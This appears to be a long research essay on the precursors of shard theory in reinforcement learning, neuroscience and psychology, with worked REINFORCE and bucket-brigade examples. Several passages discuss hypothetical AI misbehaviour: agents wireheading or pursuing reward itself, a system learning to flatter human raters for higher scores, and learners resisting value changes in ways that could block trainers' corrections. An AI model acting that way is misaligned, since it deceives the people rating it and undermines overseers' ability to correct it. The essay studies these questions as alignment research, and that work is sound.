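# The intellectual ancestors of shard theory in neuroscience, reinforcement learning and psychology

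## What shard theory claimed in 2022 and what counts as an ancestor

Shard theory is an account of how values form in people and in AI systems that learn from reward. In this theory, a value is a set of learned influences on decisions. Past rewards built up these influences, which become active in situations similar to those where the rewards occurred. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, developed the theory during 2022. They published it on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe.

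The essays belong to a sequence dated 14 July 2022. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve of them and names Charles Foster and Logan Smith as the other two authors. The main essay, *The shard theory of human values*, by Pope and Turner, came out in September and deals with people. According to an October notice from CHAI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), its starting points were reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the view that the brain works by predicting its own input. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced shard theory there as a perspective on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. This was the practical reason for studying people, because if the two processes are alike, every adult is an example of how training produces values.

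Turner recalls on the website TurnTrout that in early 2022 the two of them noticed "glaring problems" in the classical arguments about AI risk, rethought the matter and derived shard theory. Critics dispute how original the result was. The theory has many parts, and probably only some of them are new, so the first step is to separate them.

### Reward, credit and the pizza

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts and receives a number, called the reward, which an algorithm uses to change the learner. In a brain, the counterpart of the reward is a signal from inborn circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue. The policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in a given situation, and in current AI systems a neural network implements it. Rewards usually arrive some time after the actions that earned them, so learning also requires credit assignment, which means determining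 which earlier actions or computations a reward strengthens.

Turner explains credit assignment with the example of a meal in *Reward is not the optimization target*, the sequence's essay on reward. Someone goes for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment picks out the thoughts that led to it, such as that the friends would be fun, that the shop was close, and that a slice near the mouth is there to bite. These thoughts, none of which was about reward, become more likely in similar situations. If the person had walked in thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and with enough repetition the person would have come to care about reward itself.

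A world model is the learner's internal representation of how things are and what will happen next. Wireheading means acting to trigger the reward signal itself instead of pursuing the things that used to cause it.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

The main essay rests on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex's local wiring starts out more or less random, so most of what the cortex ends up containing comes from experience. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI modelled on the brain might work, calls this learning from scratch. The second is that the brain does self-supervised learning, which means it predicts its own inputs and uses the errors to correct itself. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning. All three are empirical claims, and the theory's account of humans depends on them.

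Pope and Turner then give the example of a baby who gets some juice on her tongue, more or less by accident. Inborn circuitry responds to the sugar with reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that had just been running, including something like "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it". This reflex requires no understanding of juice.

Meanwhile, self-supervised learning has been giving her a crude world model, in which a pouch can be in the room without being in sight. One day she happens to turn round and sees a pouch that was behind her. The reflex fires, she tastes the sugar, and the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. After enough of these episodes, she turns because she believes the juice is behind her. The important change is that the trigger is now an item in her picture of the room rather than a pattern in her visual field.

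The baby learns to plan last. Computations that select a movement because of its predicted result often lead to reward, so they grow stronger and give her a simple planner. By this time she has other shards, perhaps including one for the company of friendly adults. A baby who kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would seldom get either, so reward reinforces coherent plans. Pope and Turner describe how several shards produce one plan as a kind of bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to choose plans that her world model predicts will end in juice.

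The same account applies to other rewards. In CHAI's example, a person's reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. "Shard" covers more than "value" does in ordinary speech. Hardly anyone would list donuts among their values, so Pope and Turner speak of a donut shard.

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), written that August after feedback from all four of the sequence's authors, uses a lollipop instead of the juice and is more explicit about credit assignment. Inborn circuits are too simple to identify which computation led to the sugar. Udell suggests that they might strengthen everything that started running in the last thirty seconds. Such a crude rule also strengthens many computations that played no part in getting the sugar. Those that later help to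 bring more sugar keep getting stronger, while the random twitches mostly do not. Many different things that accompanied reward therefore come to influence the baby's behaviour. For Udell, the crudeness of the circuitry partly explains why people have many values instead of one.

### The eight claims

For comparison with earlier work the theory can be split into eight claims.

1. The context claim: values are influences on decisions that become active in circumstances like those in which reward strengthened them.
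2. The reinforcement claim: simple inborn reward circuits build these influences up in the course of a life, out of computations that happened to precede reward.
3. The world-model claim: values come to attach to things that the learner represents, such as juice or a friend, and for the most part not to sensations or to reward.
4. The bidding claim: the shards active at a given moment compete to sway a shared planner, and a shard need not be a full agent with plans of its own.
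5. The reward claim: reward is a signal that updates the learner. It is neither the trained learner's goal nor a utility function, meaning a measure of how good each outcome is.
6. The genome claim: genes cannot directly specify values about concepts that the brain acquires only by learning.
7. The self-protection claim: a learner's existing values resist wireheading and other changes that would work against them.
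8. The design claim: a suitably chosen training schedule can reliably produce chosen values.

These claims were not all held equally firmly, and some are several claims in one. The reward claim is the clearest case. Turner's essay presents it in two senses: trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and reward does not express how good an outcome is. A note added in September 2023 restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. These methods shift a policy directly towards actions that were followed by more reward. Turner's later restatement distinguishes three senses. The first two are that reward is not by definition the agent's goal and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. The third, which is the only prediction, is that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward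 signal.

Turner still holds all three but has withdrawn one argument for the prediction. The argument was that a system early in its training has not yet learned about reward, so it has no thoughts of reward for credit assignment to strengthen. That may be true of babies, but language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks it more likely than in 2022 that such a system could come to pursue reward.

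Turner supports the genome claim with an analogy in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. It is difficult to scan a trained neural network and find where it represents trees. Making people afraid of death directly would pose much the same problem for the genome, which would have to specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death in a brain where that concept probably won't form at a predictable place. Turner infers that there are many values and biases that genes cannot hardwire. The argument supports only the claim that hardwiring them would be difficult, so "inaccessible" in the title is too strong. Genes would also still have plenty of indirect influence, since they build the reward circuits and the learning machinery.

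The self-protection claim follows from the reward claim if the agent has foresight. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in the bin. Turner argues that once the robot's world model includes the button, the robot predicts that pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and that it would then put away less trash, so it leaves the button alone. Udell uses the same reasoning to explain why most people avoid heroin despite knowing how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry, and why a student who dislikes their own egotism might turn down a lucrative law career that would strengthen it.

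This argument has gaps, and Turner and Pope saw some of them. Foresight does not protect a robot that bumps into the button before it can predict the effects, and Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until it can. Pope remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in a way it would not endorse. But the same resistance that keeps a learner from wireheading could keep its trainers from correcting it. Leon Lang, who wrote a summary of the theory, described another route to wireheading, in which a very capable agent with a strong built-in bonus for exploration becomes curious about its own reward register. This scenario requires eight conditions to hold at once, but Lang still thought it plausible.

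The design claim was mostly a hope in 2022. Udell described the aim as finding the systematic relation between reinforcement schedules and learned values, so that developers could instil more of the values they want. Even partial success would be useful, because a few shards of human values inside an AI system could bargain with its other shards. But Udell also wrote that all the work was still to be done, and that on priors the attempt would probably fail.

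### Two other ways to divide it

Two early summaries divide the theory into claims differently. Lawrence Chan's, from December 2022, lists nine theses. Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* came out of the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers. Lang put off reading Chan's list until he had finished his own, then noted what Chan's included that his did not.

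Lang mainly divides the claims into those that need the notion of a shard and those that someone could accept without it. The second group is surprisingly large. It includes the claims that people get most of their values from learning within their lifetime, that the whole course of training determines what an agent does, and that reward is a tool for shaping an agent and not a description of the desired one. Lang lists the genome claim only as support for the claim about lifetime learning, but spreads the reward claim over several entries, one of which is that training produces agents that act and not agents that search for whatever scores highest on some internal evaluation. Among the claims that do need shards, Lang includes a late stage of reflection in which the shards reach a deal and the agent comes to behave as if it had a single coherent utility function.

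Chan put more weight on the world model and the planner. Chan's list also has four theses that Lang's lacks or barely touches: that the more agent-like shards end up in control, that a learner's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences, that those values depend relatively little on the architecture of its network, and that inner misalignment (a trained system's pursuit of a goal other than the one its training signal was meant to instil) need not be a problem. Three of the four fit under the eight claims. The thesis about agent-like shards belongs under self-protection, because such a shard can steer the learner away from situations that would strengthen its rivals. The theses about the order of experiences and inner misalignment belong under design, because a developer who can predict which values a training schedule will produce does not need a reward that describes them.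 The thesis about architecture does not fit under any of the eight, and Lang says that shard theorists only sometimes claim it.

Chan and Lang both found the central notion hard to pin down. Chan observed, in a passage that Lang quotes, that the theory makes no specific claims about what form the bids take, how the planner works, or how the bids add up to an action. Lang had trouble with the definition of a shard as a set of computations that were useful for getting reward in the past. For a simple agent trained by policy gradients, this definition nearly restates what the algorithm does, and Lang struggled to derive a falsifiable prediction from it. This matters for ancestry because a claim that rules out little is easier to find in earlier work.

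### A test of novelty

For each of the eight claims, the search for an ancestor can have one of four results. An earlier work is a documented source if a shard theory essay cites it or acknowledges using it. Turner's essay on the genome, for instance, opens by explaining its relation to an essay by Byrnes on social instincts, and it credits discussions with Pope. This shows that Turner knew Byrnes's essay, but only a comparison of the two texts can show how much of the argument came from Byrnes.

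An anticipation is an earlier work that makes the same claim but that shard theory's authors are not known to have encountered. It shows that they were not the first to make the claim, but not that they got the idea from that work, since they may well have reached it independently. The third possibility is recombination, which joins known claims in a new way. The juice story is an obvious candidate because reflexes, world models and planners all have long histories, and the question is whether anybody had already put them together in that order. A claim counts as new only if no source, anticipation or set of older parts has been found, so this verdict is always provisional.

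An ancestor should match a claim's strength as well as its content. An older alignment essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, had pointed out that reward shapes an agent in training without the agent necessarily pursuing it. Turner cites that essay and claims to go further, arguing that reward should not be thought of as encoding a goal at all and that trained agents will probably not strongly pursue any reward signal. The essay is therefore a documented source for a weak version of the reward claim, but the strong version needs a separate ancestor.

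The main risk in identifying ancestors is counting theories that only loosely resemble shard theory. For example, a theory that describes the mind as a committee in which hunger, fear and lust each argue for a course of action could easily be mistaken for shard theory, because both involve many competing parts. But if the committee members are inborn and each makes its own plans, the theory contradicts the reinforcement claim and lacks the shared planner of the bidding claim. It also leaves open whether lust has anything to do with the circumstances of past rewards.

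## The mathematics of reward: what a reinforcement update does

The reward claim is partly about an algorithm, so a reader can check some of it against formulas that are decades older than shard theory. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presents REINFORCE, a family of learning rules for neural networks with partly random outputs. REINFORCE is the textbook example of a policy-gradient method, and PPO, which AI companies have used to train language models, is a fairly small variation on it. Turner names both as the kind of algorithm that *Reward is not the optimization target* is about.

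### One update, step by step

Suppose a learner that sees a juice pouch can grab the juice, ignore it, or stimulate its own reward circuit. It keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax: it raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. It picks an action at random according to those probabilities, receives a reward, and changes all three scores:

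> change in an action's score = learning rate × reward × (1 if the learner chose that action, otherwise 0, minus the action's probability)

The learning rate is a constant that sets the step size. The bracket measures how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability would grow if that score grew, which Williams calls the characteristic eligibility. A positive reward raises the chosen action's score and lowers the others.

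Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.60 for grabbing the juice, 0.39 for ignoring it and 0.01 for stimulating the circuit, with a learning rate of 0.5. The learner grabs the juice and gets a reward of 1. The score for grabbing rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.60), or 0.20. The score for ignoring falls by 0.195 and the score for stimulating by 0.005. If the learner had instead stimulated the circuit and received a reward of 10, the score for stimulating would have risen by 0.5 × 10 × 0.99, or 4.95.

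| Action | Starting probability | After one grab that pays 1 | After one stimulation that pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the juice | 0.60 | 0.689 | 0.020 |
| Ignore it | 0.39 | 0.302 | 0.037 |
| Stimulate the reward circuit | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.943 |

The update after the grab would have been the same if the reward for stimulation had been a million. Only the reward that the learner received appears in the formula, so an untried option has no influence, however large its reward. This is Turner's pizza argument in arithmetic. But the same rule also produces the last column, where a single accident leads to a learner that stimulates its reward circuit 94 times in 100. The rule favours whatever the learner tries and is rewarded for, whether juice or wireheading, so the outcome depends on exploration, meaning how the learner comes to try things other than its current favourite.

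In Williams's networks, every unit receives the reward after the network has acted and uses it to adjust its weights. The reward is not one of the network's inputs, so a trained network could earn plenty of reward without representing reward anywhere. This is enough to support Turner's claim about reward in its weakest sense, that reward is not by definition the agent's goal.

The same formula also makes learning depend on context in a rudimentary way. When the scores depend on inputs, the change to each weight is also proportional to how active its input was at the time. If the "pouch in view" input is on and the "dog in view" input is off, a reward changes the first weight but not the second, so the stronger tendency to grab appears mainly when a pouch is in view.

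For tasks in which the reward comes only at the end, Williams adds up the eligibilities from every step and multiplies the sum by the final reward. This spreads credit or blame evenly over everything the network did, so it closely resembles the crude rule Udell suggested for the brain, which strengthens everything recent. The method was especially slow in simulations.

The full rule also includes a baseline, often a running average of past rewards, which the learner subtracts from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 2, a reward of 1 for grabbing counts as −1, and the probability of grabbing drops from 0.60 to about 0.50. A rewarded action can therefore become less likely. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the essay's original statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying that this is not true in general.

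The baseline is a weak argument for Turner's second sense, that reward does not express how good an outcome is. A reward of 101 with a baseline of 100 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with no baseline, but utilities can be shifted too, since adding a constant to every utility changes no choice. Reward shaping, an older practice in the field, provides a better argument.

### How long an option can stay untried

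REINFORCE does take account of untried options on average. Williams proved that the average update, taken over all the random choices the learner might make, points in a direction that increases expected reward. In the juice example, suppose ignoring the juice earns no reward. The learner grabs the juice six times in ten, and the score for stimulating the circuit falls by 0.005. It ignores the juice about four times in ten, and the score doesn't change. It stimulates the circuit one time in a hundred, and the score rises by 4.95. On average, the score rises by about 0.047 per update, although 99 of every 100 updates lower it or leave it unchanged.

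Some commenters on Turner's essay argued about this gap. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number and wonders whether increasing it would be good. Dai thought training would nudge the agent towards answering yes, because that answer leads to more reward. Pope replied that the algorithm is not that clever, and that there is no gradient towards yes if the agent never explores in that direction. Vaniver, by contrast, expected training to increase any weight that governs how much the agent cares about reward. Oliver Sourbut observed that this push exists with unlimited exploration, but that an algorithm working from samples cannot strengthen an action the agent has never tried, except as a side effect of how the network generalises. In terms of the juice example, Pope was describing the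 actual update and Vaniver something closer to the average one. Vaniver's case is stronger if the agent's interest in reward already affects some of its behaviour, because the samples then carry information about that interest.

How long the circuit stays untried depends on details that have nothing to do with values. If ignoring the juice is no longer an option, grabbing starts at 0.99 and stimulating at 0.01. Under the softmax rule, each rewarded grab lowers the probability of stimulating from 1/100 to roughly 1/101, then 1/102, and so on. About half of such learners will stimulate the circuit within a hundred tries, and about nine in ten within a thousand. Williams also discusses linear reward-inaction, a rule in the same family, which adjusts the probability directly instead of through a score. At the same learning rate, each rewarded grab halves the remaining probability of stimulating,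 so only about 2 per cent of learners ever try it and the rest settle on the juice permanently. Williams points out that this rule always has some chance of settling on the worse action, even though it moves towards the better one on average.

One version of REINFORCE nearly always ends in wireheading, given enough tries, while another almost never does. These figures don't carry over to a robot that would have to take a long series of steps, none encouraged by earlier rewards, to reach its own reward register. Byrnes added that nobody would want a general-purpose agent to explore thoroughly, since that would include dropping an anvil on its own head. Designers would have to make it explore selectively, and a capable agent could decide for itself what to avoid.

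Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on training AI with human feedback, was not persuaded. He argued that incomplete exploration will teach an agent to value the task rather than the reward only if the two coincide perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave a realistic case in which they don't coincide. When people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer will get the highest rating.

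Opportunities like this don't depend on a rare accident. Suppose a system is equally likely to give an honest answer, which earns a reward of 1, or a flattering one, which earns 1.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, the average update raises the score for flattery by 0.0125, and the system samples both answers all the time. At first this might only produce a preference for flattery. But a system that works out what the rater will like earns more in every such case, whatever the topic, and the exploration argument is no defence against this. Byrnes answered that reward and task might go together in the first few rewarded episodes, so the agent could come to want either or both, and he thought it hard to predict which. If it came to want the task, and by then understood its situation, it could avoid experiences that would change this. That seems plausible for a reward button that the agent can anticipate,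 but much less so for thousands of small differences between a good answer and a well-rated one.

### Guarantees of optimality

Turner was arguing against an inference from convergence theorems. These theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning method will reach the optimal policy, defined as the one that collects the most reward. If stimulating the circuit yields the most reward, any method with such a guarantee must end up doing so.

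*Reward is not the optimization target* uses the example of value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and recalculates each entry as the highest available sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, while juice within reach is worth 1. The learner doesn't need to have made the trip before, because the calculation covers every action in the table. In Turner's version, the distant reward is cocaine on the other side of the world, and after enough recalculation the learner sets off to get it.

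Value iteration needs a complete and correct account of what every action does. Methods that learn from experience can get similar guarantees if they keep trying every action in every situation. Turner objects that an AI that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so the theorems don't apply to general agents in the real world "even a little". This is fair for a robot in a kitchen, but too sweeping for a game or simulation that can restart after each disaster, where a lot of reinforcement learning takes place. In 1992, Williams listed the lack of a general convergence theory among the main disadvantages of REINFORCE.

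### Systems that plan, and systems that learn to learn

A system that looks ahead can pursue a reward it has never encountered. Turner already accepted in his 2022 essay that one such system, AIXI, would wirehead. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, and Turner treated it as irrelevant to real systems. He also granted that the choice of algorithm might affect his prediction about what agents will value, but he expected the main lessons to apply generally. A September 2023 note limited the essay's claims to model-free policy gradients.

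Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks even the narrower version goes too far, and has two objections. The first concerns AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which combines a network that estimates the chance of winning with a search through possible continuations. Gwern complained that Turner dismisses such planning programs as exceptions. Turner replied that most of the optimisation in AlphaZero does not come from searching on the reward, and that the trained system might pursue something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. Gwern answered that a deep enough search reaches finished games and replaces the estimates with real results, so the network only provides shortcuts for a search whose target is the reward. As evidence, Gwern noted that such programs sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer,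 because the reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

The safe play counts against the idea that AlphaZero aims to capture pieces. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero aims to win or to get reward, because in these games winning and getting the reward are the same event. A test would need a position in which AlphaZero could get the reward without winning, and the rules of Go don't allow one.

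Gwern's second objection is that REINFORCE itself can train a system that pursues reward. In a task with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, a simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left until it has been retrained for a long time. This network fits Turner's description well. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained with the same rule while it receives its past rewards as input and the rewards swap from time to time. It learns to infer from recent rewards which lever is rewarded, and to pull that one. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches with no further change to its weights. Researchers call this meta-learning because a slow learning process has produced a faster one inside the network.

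This case falls within the scope of Turner's note, since REINFORCE uses no model of the environment. Whether it refutes the essay depends on Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. With two levers, there is no task apart from the reward, so the case cannot show that preference. A second defence is that once the weights stop changing, the number in the network's input no longer updates anything, so strictly the network is pursuing an input that used to accompany its reward. I would not rely on this second defence, and it would not reassure anyone worried about an AI that seizes control of the number.

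Training tends to produce this behaviour when the system is shown its past rewards and what earns reward keeps changing. Nothing in the update rule prevents it.

### Who had already separated reward from goals

Deriving a claim from the mathematics of 1992 does not show that anyone had already drawn that conclusion. Williams described the learning system's objective as a search for the weights with the highest expected reward, and the paper does not discuss what a trained network would itself pursue. A 1996 survey of the field, in a section on *REINFORCE Algorithms*, summarises the same work as a study of choosing actions to maximise immediate reward. Lecture slides on *Multi-arm Bandits* from McGill University give the agent's goal as maximising long-term return. Turner reports having believed that reward was the trained agent's target, despite writing a doctoral thesis on the theory of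 reinforcement learning.

A learner rewarded only at the end of a long task may never reach the reward, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can reinforce the wrong behavior. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, with extra reward that seemed sensible, but the cyclist rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

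Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained such failures and showed how to avoid them. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for a step is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding towards it, so riding in a loop adds nothing to its total. They proved that adding reward in this form never changes which policy is optimal, and that no other form guarantees this in every environment. Lecture notes on *Reward Shaping* trace part of the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

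This is the better argument for Turner's second sense. As Ng and colleagues note, the freedom to choose a potential goes beyond the rescaling that utility theory allows. Two designers can give very different rewards for the same step and still have the same best policy, so the reward for a step doesn't measure how good that step is. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* goes further, showing that among learners that store an estimate of future reward for each action, one that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with suitably different estimates. The extra reward here only changes the learner, and the designer could make the same change by setting different starting estimates.

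Turner cites reward shaping in a footnote as the most prominent counterexample to the view that reward represents final preferences. It is therefore a documented source for that part of the claim, but only for a weaker version, because the original reward still defines success in the shaping literature.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separated the designer's goal from the reward. The paper starts from the fact that an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal, and it treats evolution as the designer. Evolution's criterion is fitness, roughly reproductive success, so the question is which reward function would lead a learning animal to the highest fitness. In their experiments, a range of reward functions led to higher fitness than rewarding the learner for fitness itself. The paper anticipated something close to Turner's advice to treat reward as a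 tool for shaping an agent and not as a description of what the designer wants, though Turner's essay does not cite it. But the learner in their framework still has the task of maximising the reward it is given. Turner's prediction concerns a different gap, between the reward and what the learner comes to want. Alignment researchers had already written about that gap in *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *Utility ≠ Reward*.

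### The reward hypothesis and a partial retraction

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, holds the reward hypothesis, the view that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton and Singh, built on this by proposing that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour with most, if not all, of the abilities studied as intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence.

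Turner's first reaction to the paper was that its thesis was "just so wrong". In a comment on the post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner took the paper as proof that experts in reinforcement learning did not understand the post's point, and reported searching for fifteen minutes without finding anyone who had objected on these grounds. Another commenter replied with the paper's summary and suggested distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. The summary makes sense as a statement about the algorithm, since a process that keeps selecting for more reward might produce perception and language in an agent that cares only about juice.

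After rereading the paper, Turner agreed that he had misunderstood part of it, found it "much less egregious" and provisionally retracted the comment. He still disagreed with parts of the paper and thought Sutton and the others had missed the key points. Filan made a similar defence of the sentences that Turner had collected from articles on reinforcement learning. In one of them, from a survey of the field, the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises long-run reinforcement. Filan said this is true in the sense that researchers would replace a training algorithm that didn't find such a policy if they thought another one could.

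The reward hypothesis is that a reward can express any goal, so it conflicts more directly with Turner's second sense than with the prediction. Even that conflict is limited, because Sutton's hypothesis requires only that some reward function fits each goal, and the shaping theorem shows that many do. Neither the hypothesis nor the summary of *Reward Is Enough* settles whether an agent trained on one of these functions will adopt the goal.

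## Earlier learning programs whose parts bid for control

The bidding claim divides a policy into shards that compete to influence a shared planner, whereas REINFORCE's formula adjusts a single policy without dividing it into competing parts. Designs with competing parts go back to the 1950s. A design counts as an ancestor only if its parts compete over what to do and reward has made them strong.

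In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a design for a program that recognises patterns such as Morse code. It is made of small routines called demons. The lowest demons detect features, and each demon above them adds up the evidence for one candidate and "shouts" in proportion to the total. A decision demon picks the loudest. The program learns by changing the weight of each piece of evidence. The demons compete over how to classify the input, but none proposes an action.

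Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind made of simple agents, none of which is intelligent on its own. In an early section, *The World of Blocks*, agents called Find, Grasp and Move have to cooperate to build a tower, which would fall if Find chose a block already holding it up. Elsewhere agents compete for control of behaviour, though Minsky gave no formula for an agent's strength. If two agents under the same superior stay in conflict, the superior becomes weaker relative to its own rivals, so a child who can't decide between building and wrecking goes off to eat.

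The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised unconscious processes compete for a workspace that can hold very little at once, and the brain broadcasts the winner's content to all the others. One reader of Pope and Turner's main essay saw a clear analogy with shards bidding for dominance. The workspace is a bit like the planner that shards share. But the theory is about which contents become conscious, and it doesn't require that reward built the competing processes.

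### Holland's rules and the bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, explained how rules compete in a classifier system, a kind of learning program that he had invented in the 1970s. Each rule has a condition and an action. When the messages posted at a given moment satisfy its condition, the rule can post a message of its own, which may move the body or satisfy the condition of another rule. Often more rules match than the system can use, so they bid:

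> bid = constant × specificity × strength

Strength is a number that the program keeps for each rule and updates with experience. Specificity measures how detailed the rule's condition is, and the constant is a fraction such as 1/8. The highest bidders act. The program subtracts each winner's bid from its strength and gives that amount to the rules whose messages satisfied the winner's condition. When a reward arrives, the rules active then share it equally. The method is called the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire, because credit moves back along a sequence one rule at a time.

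Suppose a baby has two such rules, "juice behind, turn round" and "juice in front, grab". Each starts at strength 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. Getting the juice brings a reward of 50. The grabbing rule can act only when juice is in view and the turning rule has sent it a message. On the first trial the turning rule wins and gives up 10. No other rule receives this 10, because the turning rule was triggered by the senses. The grabbing rule then wins, passes 10 to the turning rule and collects the 50. On the second trial the grabbing rule, now at strength 140, bids 14, so the turning rule gives up 10 and gets 14 back.

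| After trial | Strength of "turn round" | Strength of "grab" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 111 | 208 |
| 10 | 206 | 361 |
| Many | near 500 | near 500 |

Turning round never earns a reward directly, but it becomes as strong as grabbing. Both strengths level off near 500 because at that level a tenth of the strength equals the reward.

Holland also considered whether a rule could collect these payments without helping to get the juice. If the baby has a rule that posts the right message but only waves an arm, the juice stays out of view and the grabbing rule doesn't act. The waving rule gives up the strength it bid and gets none back, so after seven attempts it has lost more than half its strength.

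Long sequences are harder to learn because a reward takes about as many repetitions to reach an early rule as there are steps between the two. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout the sequence, such as one for going home. Because the general rule is active both at the start and on arrival, when the reward comes, the rule that began the journey gains strength the next time.

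Bids also depend on context. A specific rule outbids a general one of equal strength, so "if juice is in front of me and it is my sister's, leave it" can override "if juice is in front of me, grab it" without erasing it. The exception also keeps the general rule from losing strength by acting in the wrong situation. Holland describes a rule's strength as an estimate of its usefulness "in the contexts in which it is activated". This is close to shard theory's claim about context, though his rules are much simpler than most values.

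Pope and Turner's baby also learns to grab before she learns to turn, but the reward strengthens both movements directly, and the trigger becomes an item in her world model. A classifier system could post an internal message meaning "juice behind", but Holland's payment scheme does not explain how the system would learn what such a message should represent.

### Several learners in one robot

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, gave each competing part its own reward function. Several learners share a simulated robot, and each uses Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. For each situation, a learner also learns a weight, W, which estimates how much reward it loses when the robot follows another learner's suggestion. The robot follows the learner with the highest weight.

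W-learning can give a different result from obeying the learner that expects the most reward. Suppose one learner expects a reward of 1.1 from the first action and 1 from the second, while another expects 0 and 0.9. If the robot obeys the learner with the highest expectation, it takes the first action and the second learner gets nothing. The first learner would lose only 0.1 if the other chose, while the second would lose 0.9, so under W-learning the robot takes the second action and both do well.

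In one test the robot had to carry food to a nest while avoiding predators. One learner received reward for picking up food, one for reaching the nest and one for shaking off a predator. The best foraging combination collected about 7.2 pieces of food per 100 steps and met a predator about once in 2,000 steps, although no learner had the whole task as its goal. In a combination that Humphrys analysed in detail, the food learner controlled the robot until the robot picked up food. Then the food learner's weight dropped and the nest learner took over.

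*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compared several such schemes in a simulated house robot that cleans, puts out fires and follows strangers. A single Q-learner trained on the overall score scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with fixed priorities scored 8.6. W-learning scored 13.4, and a version in which the learners could compare one another's proposed actions scored 18.2.

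These scores make W-learning look better than it is, because a genetic search had tuned the learners' reward sizes to raise the overall score. But another system, with five learners and a trained switch that chose between them, scored 13.6 without that search. So dividing up the task seems to have helped by itself, at least when a person chose sensible divisions.

W-learning is in one respect a weaker precedent for the bidding claim than classifier systems, because its learners are full agents, each able to run the robot alone, and the designer supplies their goals. They resemble built-in drives such as hunger and fear more than a juice shard that grew out of a reflex.

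Two of Humphrys's untested ideas are closer to shard theory. One is to add up all the learners' expectations for each action and choose the action with the highest total, which can produce a compromise that no learner suggested. The other is a mind whose existing learners are hard to displace, because their weights rise when a newcomer's actions start to reduce their reward. This is an early, weak version of the self-protection claim. The defence needs no foresight, and it protects a learner's control of the robot but not what it has learned.

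### An economy of small programs

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) proposed a system called Hayek, in which the price of the right to act comes to estimate future reward. His *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) reported that Hayek could learn to solve arbitrary problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about moving blocks between stacks, though it needed some simple features and extra rewards for partial progress.

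*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) described a later version. Each part is a short computer program with its own money. Before every auction, each program simulates its actions and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions, and receives any reward plus the next winner's bid. Rich programs produce mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes programs whose money falls below the amount they started with.

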